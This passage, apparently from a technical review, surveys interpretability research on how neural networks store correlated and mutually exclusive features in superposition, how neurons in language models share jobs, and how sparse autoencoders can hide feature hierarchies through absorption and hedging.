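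Word frequency also affected the arrangement of the vectors. As the width increased, the vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the rarer Roman numerals were still arranged in order. Larger blocks of text had the opposite effect to larger width. They made more words active per sample but also made the samples more predictable, so fewer principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance and linear readouts could reproduce more of the network's output.

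A circle or a map in the activations doesn't always come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no pair was correlated. Its activations still contained a map, because the task requires coordinates. The full network was 98 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 93 per cent when only the coordinate dimensions were kept, and 22 per cent when they were removed.

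### Why the two sets of experiments differ

Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tend to be perpendicular, whereas Prieto and colleagues found them close together. Both minimise squared reconstruction error, so the training objective does not explain the difference.

Much of the difference comes from the data. Each pair in the earlier experiments has its own independent strengths, so every principal component contains a substantial part of the variance. Projecting onto a few components merges the pairs, as Prieto and colleagues point out. With thousands of words, a few hundred components capture much of the variation, and projecting onto them can keep many words partly distinct. Weight decay also encourages overlap.

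The two results also agree more than they seem to, because both show features that are perpendicular when there is room and side by side when there isn't.

The smallest possible case, two yes-or-no features with frequency 0.01 sharing one dimension, shows where the balance lies. Opposite directions fail only when both features are active. If the features instead point in the same direction, and each read-off takes half of the activation, both read 1/2 when exactly one is active. A hand calculation gives these total squared errors:

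| Correlation | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| 0.3 | 0.0061 | 0.0069 |
| 0.5 | 0.0101 | 0.0050 |
| 0.9 | 0.0180 | 0.0010 |

The shared direction becomes better when each feature is active in more than a third of the cases where the other is active. At this frequency, that threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33.

### Does the benefit carry over to computation?

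Reconstruction rewards a good guess about a typical partner. A later layer may need to know exactly what a guess can't supply.

In the shared direction above, the activation equals the number of active features (0, 1 or 2). If the correlation is 0.9, the read-offs explain 95 per cent of the variance of A and B. But "A without B" and "B without A" produce the same activation, so no read-off of any kind can explain more than about half of the variance of either case. These cases are rare, so confusing them adds little to the reconstruction error, even when a task depends entirely on them.

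One dimension can't be used both to compute the AND of A and B and to distinguish A alone from B alone. If the two features share a direction, ReLU(a − 1) computes their AND exactly, because the activation a reaches 2 only when both are active, but A alone looks the same as B alone. If they have opposite directions, A alone and B alone can be distinguished, but an input with both looks the same as an input with neither, so their AND can't be computed.

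In clusters of more than two features, the layer can't compute the AND of a particular pair. If three features share a direction, an activation of 2 could come from any of the three pairs. The layer also can't compute the AND of one feature in a cluster and one outside it. If A and B share a direction and C is outside the cluster, "A and C" looks the same as "B and C".

Partial overlap has a similar effect on unusual combinations. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", which lacks the familiar context that helps decoding. Suppose a neuron computes the AND of "Christmas" and "July" by adding their readings and subtracting 1. If "July" reads 1 and "Christmas" reads 0.2, as it does when active alone in the network of Prieto and colleagues, the neuron outputs 0.2 instead of 1. Lowering the threshold would recover this case, but the neuron would then respond more easily to July texts that contain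 a few wintry words but aren't about Christmas.

This damage comes from discarding the differences between overlapping features to save dimensions, not from the overlap itself. Garg and colleagues showed that features with nearly the same direction can still have accurate read-offs if the layer is wide enough to preserve those differences.

Wiring a layer according to known clusters can still help it compute. In the random-subset layer of Hänni and colleagues, every active feature that shares a neuron with A and C can disturb their AND. Suppose A and C come from different clusters and each feature connects to a neuron with probability 0.05. If A and nine other members of the two clusters are active but C is not, the reading for "A and C" averages about 0.45 when it should be 0.

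If each neuron connects to at most one member of any cluster, the neurons that connect to both A and C connect to none of the other nine, and the reading is exactly 0. A cluster of ten can follow this rule while each member keeps its connection probability of 0.05, so A and C share as many neurons as before. ANDs within a cluster need separate neurons, but they make up only 0.9 per cent of all pairs when 1,000 features form clusters of ten.

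This design was derived by hand. It reverses the rule for exclusive groups, whose members can safely share a neuron because they never occur together. It resembles the nearly perpendicular sets that Elhage and colleagues found when networks stored correlated features. But their experiments, like the word experiments of Prieto and colleagues, trained networks only to reproduce their inputs, so it is not known whether training would produce this design.

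### Agreement between training runs

One experiment, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), did use a task that requires telling features apart. The networks had to pass the evidence for all classes through a narrow layer and then pick the class with the most evidence. When the data activated classes in pairs, the two members of a pair ended up perpendicular. This fits the idea that networks avoid overlap between features they need to compare, although the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for reconstruction also made pairs perpendicular when there was room.

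Stevinson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether separately trained networks would arrange the classes in the same way. For each of ten networks, they listed the cosine of the angle between every two class directions, then correlated the lists for all 45 pairs of networks. A correlation of 1 means identical arrangements. In the "global" condition, the classes form a ring and neighbours often occur together.

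| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Independent classes can take almost any arrangement, so the arrangement differs between runs. Correlating classes in pairs constrains only the angle within each pair, and this constraint matters less as the number of classes grows. Correlating them in a ring fixes nearly everything about the arrangement except its overall rotation.

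Elhage and colleagues point out that if networks grouped unrelated features on neurons at random, interpretability researchers could detect those neurons by comparing training runs, because the groupings would differ. This method can fail when features are strongly correlated, because the same groupings can recur in every run.

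## What trained networks show

Features that share a neuron in a trained language model are usually related in meaning. Some exclude each other and others tend to occur together, and there is little evidence so far that exclusivity determines which features share a neuron. Small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but the clearest example has independent inputs. Dependence between features is hard to measure in large models because the usual tool for finding features can make related ones look exclusive.

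### What a neuron adds to the output

Earlier studies mostly described neurons by the inputs that activate them, and many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated topics. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study for Anthropic, instead examined what each neuron contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron in an MLP always adds the same vector to the activations, multiplied by its own activation.

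To interpret that vector, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which estimates which words a direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce. The J-lens averages this effect over many positions in text, and some positions add a lot of noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

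By contrast, a neuron in the random-subset layer of Hänni and colleagues receives about 50 features when there are 1,000 features and the connection probability is 0.05. Its output goes into the read-offs for all 1,225 pairs of those 50 features, so it contributes to hundreds of unrelated ANDs every time it fires. The low rate in Shone and Dunlap's sample suggests that most neurons in language models don't work this way. It doesn't rule the design out, because a vector that adds a little to a thousand concepts might look like noise in the J-lens instead of two clear concepts.

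The result also limits how exclusive features can share neurons. If one neuron serves two features that never occur together but need different outputs, its fixed output vector has to contain both outputs, so the neuron adds both whenever either feature is active. Other neurons can cancel the wrong output, or a later threshold can remove it, but the neuron itself still contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap rarely saw neurons that did this.

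Two features can share a neuron more easily if they need the same output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, one neuron adds the word "John" both when a text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Few texts discuss both, so the neuron's inputs look like two nearly exclusive features, but the neuron doesn't depend on their exclusivity. If a text did mention both, the neuron might add "John" too strongly, but "John" would still be right.

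### Two signs on one neuron

Unlike ReLU neurons, the neurons in many current language models can have clearly negative activations. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to a ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be positive or negative, so a neuron can add or subtract its output vector.

Two exclusive features could share a neuron by taking one sign each, much like two features stored as an opposite pair. Sharing this way could at most double the number of jobs per neuron.

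*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. It presents its main claim as a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

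These percentages depend on how weak an activation the audit includes and on what counts as one job. For strong activations alone, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that about 97 per cent of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures. Either way, the audit counts a neuron with unrelated jobs on its two poles as two clean poles. It is therefore good evidence against arbitrary mixing within a pole, but it doesn't measure how often exclusive features share a neuron by taking opposite signs.

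### Related features share neurons

In Cammarata's examples, a single neuron responds to related features. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Cammarata calls the process behind this "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron comes to respond during training to new features related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

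Texts about Trump often mention MAGA hats, so these two features belong to a co-occurring cluster. One neuron responds to both, whereas the hand-derived design for clusters connects each neuron to at most one member. This fits better with the overlapping word directions that Prieto and colleagues found. The model may still distinguish the hat from the person using other neurons.

Mutually exclusive features also share neurons, at least in image models. Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another well-known example, a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks they misinterpreted it, because no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

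Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small ones, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in large ones the kinds have separate neurons.

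A car can be only one kind of car, so a designer could pack the features for different kinds tightly and use thresholds to separate them. The small networks seem to take a simpler approach and represent only the parent feature, "car", which saves neurons by dropping the distinctions between kinds. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues similarly merged correlated features when they lacked room to represent them separately.

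Factual recall follows a similar pattern. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. In an associative memory with random directions, the neurons that had to be changed would be a random mixture.

### How many neurons a token needs

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines whether a neuron with several functions performs them in separate circumstances. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which MLP neurons are divided into blocks called experts and a router selects a few experts for each token. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes.

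Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The rest had a small number of modes, and some neurons had unrelated ones. A neuron's modes differ in how it interacts with other parts of the network, so other active neurons can indicate which mode applies. Exclusivity would help because those neurons can indicate the mode clearly only if one mode applies at a time.

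Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9 per cent. Strong activations were the easiest to describe. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of measurement on 23 open models, with the same 2.9 per cent limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5 per cent. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to 286,000.

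By a hand calculation, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the 0.84 power of the total number of neurons. Many capacity theorems are easiest to apply when the sparsity limit stays fixed as the number of features grows. If the number of active features grows at all like the number of active neurons, a fixed limit describes larger language models badly. But neurons aren't the same as features, and the counts cover all layers together, so they don't give a sparsity limit for any one layer.

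The router may also explain some of the apparent cleanness. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the same tokens. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Routing does let a model use exclusivity without any sharing, by keeping exclusive features in different experts and running only the relevant expert.

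### Training can produce computation in superposition

There is evidence from small networks that training can produce layers that compute more features than they have neurons. Adler, Shavit and Dan Alistarh reported in 2025 that networks trained to compute Boolean expressions develop "feature channels", which are sets of neurons shared by the inputs to a feature, like the channels in Adler and Shavit's earlier construction. Channels for different features overlap, so individual neurons take part in several computations.

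A 2026 experiment on "compressed computation" examines one trained network more fully. The network has 100 inputs and a single layer of 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and it has to output the ReLU of every input. Each input is active independently on 2 per cent of samples, so two are active on average. The network leaves out a connection that let inputs bypass the neurons in an earlier version. That version had seemed to compute in superposition, but other researchers traced its advantage to the connection.

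When trained to minimize squared error, the network computed half of the 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, or any other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, it computed all 100 about equally well.

A hand calculation explains why squared error doesn't favour sharing. When each input has one active feature of strength 1, each feature produces a point in a 50-dimensional space, and the outputs are weighted sums of those 50 coordinates. A standard matrix theorem implies that the total squared error over the 100 features is at least 50, however the layer uses its neurons. A layer that computes 50 features exactly and ignores the other 50 already reaches this minimum, an average of 0.5 per feature.

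The fourth power gives large errors more weight. Ignoring half of the features still gives a loss of 0.5 on average. If the network instead outputs every active feature at half strength and spreads the remaining error evenly over the other outputs, the loss is only about 0.06.

The calculation assumes that only one feature is active at a time, so it also applies to 100 inputs that form a single exclusive group. Exclusivity alone wouldn't make sharing worthwhile for this network under squared error, because the network applies no threshold after the read-offs. Linear read-offs had the same weakness for features arranged on a circle or in opposite pairs.

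In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature has its own codeword of five to seven neurons. Its weights to those neurons are large and positive (about 0.34), and its weights to the rest are slightly negative (about −0.02). Each neuron belongs to about twelve codewords. To test this description, the researchers moved the activations for one feature onto the codeword neurons of another. The largest output was then always the second feature.

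They could also rebuild the network from its codewords and three numbers, one for each of the two weights and one for the scale of the read-offs, with only 13 per cent more loss. Codewords designed by hand to overlap evenly did about as well. This is close to the random-subset wiring of Hänni and colleagues, although the network computes ReLUs instead of ANDs.

The inputs were independent, so the experiment doesn't test how dependence changes the codewords. The theory suggests that training might let the codewords of mutually exclusive inputs overlap more than those of inputs that can be active together. The benefit would be limited, because even a single active feature leaks through shared neurons into the outputs of inactive ones.

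### How an autoencoder can hide a hierarchy

The direct way to look for exclusive groups and clusters in a language model would be to recover its features and count how often they fire together. Features are usually recovered with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations from a few active units, called latents. Its training balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty on the number or total strength of active latents, and this penalty makes the counts unreliable.

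A faithful autoencoder uses two latents for each terrier, one for "dog" and one for "terrier". But a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs a terrier just as well, and the "dog" latent can then fire only for other dogs. Researchers call this absorption, because the latent for the narrower feature has absorbed the broader one. In a known example, a latent for words that start with S fails to fire on certain ones.

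If the absorption is complete, the parent and child latents are mutually exclusive, even though the real features occur together on 1,000 inputs per million. Cole's coefficient, which measures dependence relative to its possible range, is 1 for the features and −1 for the latents.

An autoencoder can also fail to show clusters of correlated features. If it has fewer latents than there are features, one latent can cover several features that often occur together, which researchers call hedging. The cluster then looks like a single feature, so the correlations within it don't show up.

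Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder latents. Using neurons avoids absorption by a second network, but a neuron that responds to both Trump and MAGA hats still hides their co-occurrence, as a merged latent does.

### Combinations instead of features

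An earlier toy experiment shows how an autoencoder can change the exclusive groups. It used two exclusive pairs of features, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂. Each sample activated one feature from each pair, and a small network stored all four features in two dimensions, with the members of each pair in opposite directions. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on those two dimensions.

The autoencoders mostly learned combinations, such as "x₁ with y₁", instead of the four features. When both active features always had the same strength, four combination latents could describe every sample using one latent each. Two exclusive groups of two features would then look like one group of four mutually exclusive features. With twelve months and seven weekdays, the same effect would replace 19 features with 84 combinations.

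These autoencoders tend to learn diagonal latents because the sparsity penalty depends on the total strength of the latents. If both features have strength 1, the penalty is 2 for separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, for one latent of unit length along the diagonal. When the strengths vary independently between 0 and 1, a hand calculation gives an average penalty of 1 for separate latents and 0.94 for diagonal ones. The difference is small, but almost all of the autoencoders in the experiment still learned the diagonals.

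It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. With equal strengths, every sample lies on one of the two diagonals, so the combinations are arguably the more natural description. With independent strengths, the samples fill a square evenly, and nothing in the activations identifies the original axes, so an autoencoder can't recover the original features. The experiment is also very small, and a larger space with more varied inputs may give an autoencoder enough information to separate the groups.

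### A benchmark with known features

SynthSAEBench tests autoencoders at a larger scale on data whose true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso place 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on each sample. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees with mutually exclusive siblings, and the other 5,504 belong to no tree. A child feature's strength rises and falls with its parent's, and weak random correlations link features throughout the data.

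The researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each, fewer than the number of features, because autoencoders for language models probably have the same shortage. They then checked how well each latent detected its best-matching feature. The best kind, called Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Its early latents have to reconstruct the data by themselves, which encourages them to represent general concepts. Simple linear classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain more information than the autoencoders recover.

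With stronger random correlations, most of the autoencoders reconstructed the data better but detected features slightly worse, as one would expect if a latent covers several correlated features. The effect was small, perhaps because overlapping directions and the trees already caused most of the errors. In general, good reconstruction was a poor guide to how well an autoencoder recovered features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the data best but recovered features poorly. As overlap between directions increased, their reconstruction improved even though their latents matched the features less well.

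Even an F1 score of 0.88 can give badly wrong co-occurrence counts. Take two exclusive features that are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, and assume that precision and recall are both 0.88, so that 12 per cent of each latent's firings are false. A hand calculation gives the number of inputs per million on which both detectors fire:

| Detector | False firings spread at random | Half of false firings on the other feature |
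|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latent, F1 of 0.88 | 23 | 1,060 |
| Classifier with labels, F1 of 0.974 | 4 | 190 |

The true number of coincidences is zero, and independent features would coincide on 100 inputs per million. If the errors are random, the pair looks nearly exclusive. But siblings such as "terrier" and "spaniel" are easy to confuse, and if half of each classifier's false firings occur on inputs that contain the sibling, the exclusive pair looks like a strong cluster. Even the accurate classifiers would then give almost twice as many coincidences as independence predicts.

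Existing benchmarks are little help in choosing an autoencoder for this purpose. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures of autoencoder quality and found that two failed. One tests whether removing the latents for one class, such as a profession, leaves the other classes in the same category unharmed. The other tests whether removing latents can separate two concepts that occur together in biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male. Of the six measures, these two are the closest to exclusivity and co-occurrence. At some settings, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained.

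### When one latent replaces a family

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to predict when an autoencoder merges sibling features, which share a parent direction v of length 1. Each child has the direction v + αr, where r is the child's own direction, perpendicular to v and to the other children's r, and α sets how distinctive the children are. The autoencoder's loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for every active latent.

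If k children are active, there are two simple ways to encode them:

- One latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and costs λk.
- A single latent along v misses everything distinctive about the children and costs α²k + λ.

The single parent latent gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four, so children merge at a lower λ when more of them are active together.

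Zhang and colleagues let siblings be active independently, so their result doesn't cover exclusive siblings, but the losses for that case are easy to compare by hand. When only one child is active, the loss is λ with the child's own latent and α² + λ with the parent latent. The child's latent gives the lower loss for any λ, so exclusive siblings shouldn't merge for this reason. They are prone to the other kind of absorption because the child's latent already includes v, so a separate parent latent would add λ to the loss without improving the reconstruction.

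In synthetic data, the point at which the parent latent became the more efficient encoding in at least half of the relevant samples was always within about 5 per cent of the prediction. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the test compared the efficiency of the two encodings directly. Autoencoders trained on such data matched the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had families of 16, the autoencoders kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's distinctive parts.

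The evidence from a real language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues first committed to a test on Pythia-160m, a small model, using families of nouns from WordNet. The test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the estimated threshold and a measure of absorption. The measured correlation was +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size.

They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the autoencoder's directions match a family's parent direction and its children's directions. The measure gave correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 in two layers, after correcting for family size, on families they had not used to develop it. Replacing the real siblings with children from other families removed the effect. These results support the idea that autoencoders allocate latents by family, but they come from a single model and a measure chosen after the planned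 one had failed. Adding the parent direction to the activations had the same median effect on the output as adding a child direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the parent separately.

Experiments with sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights show that the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish learned features from structure already present in the inputs. Random networks may largely preserve that structure, so a cluster or exclusive group among the latents could come from the text alone. Repeating the count on a randomly initialised copy of the model would help to show whether training contributed anything.
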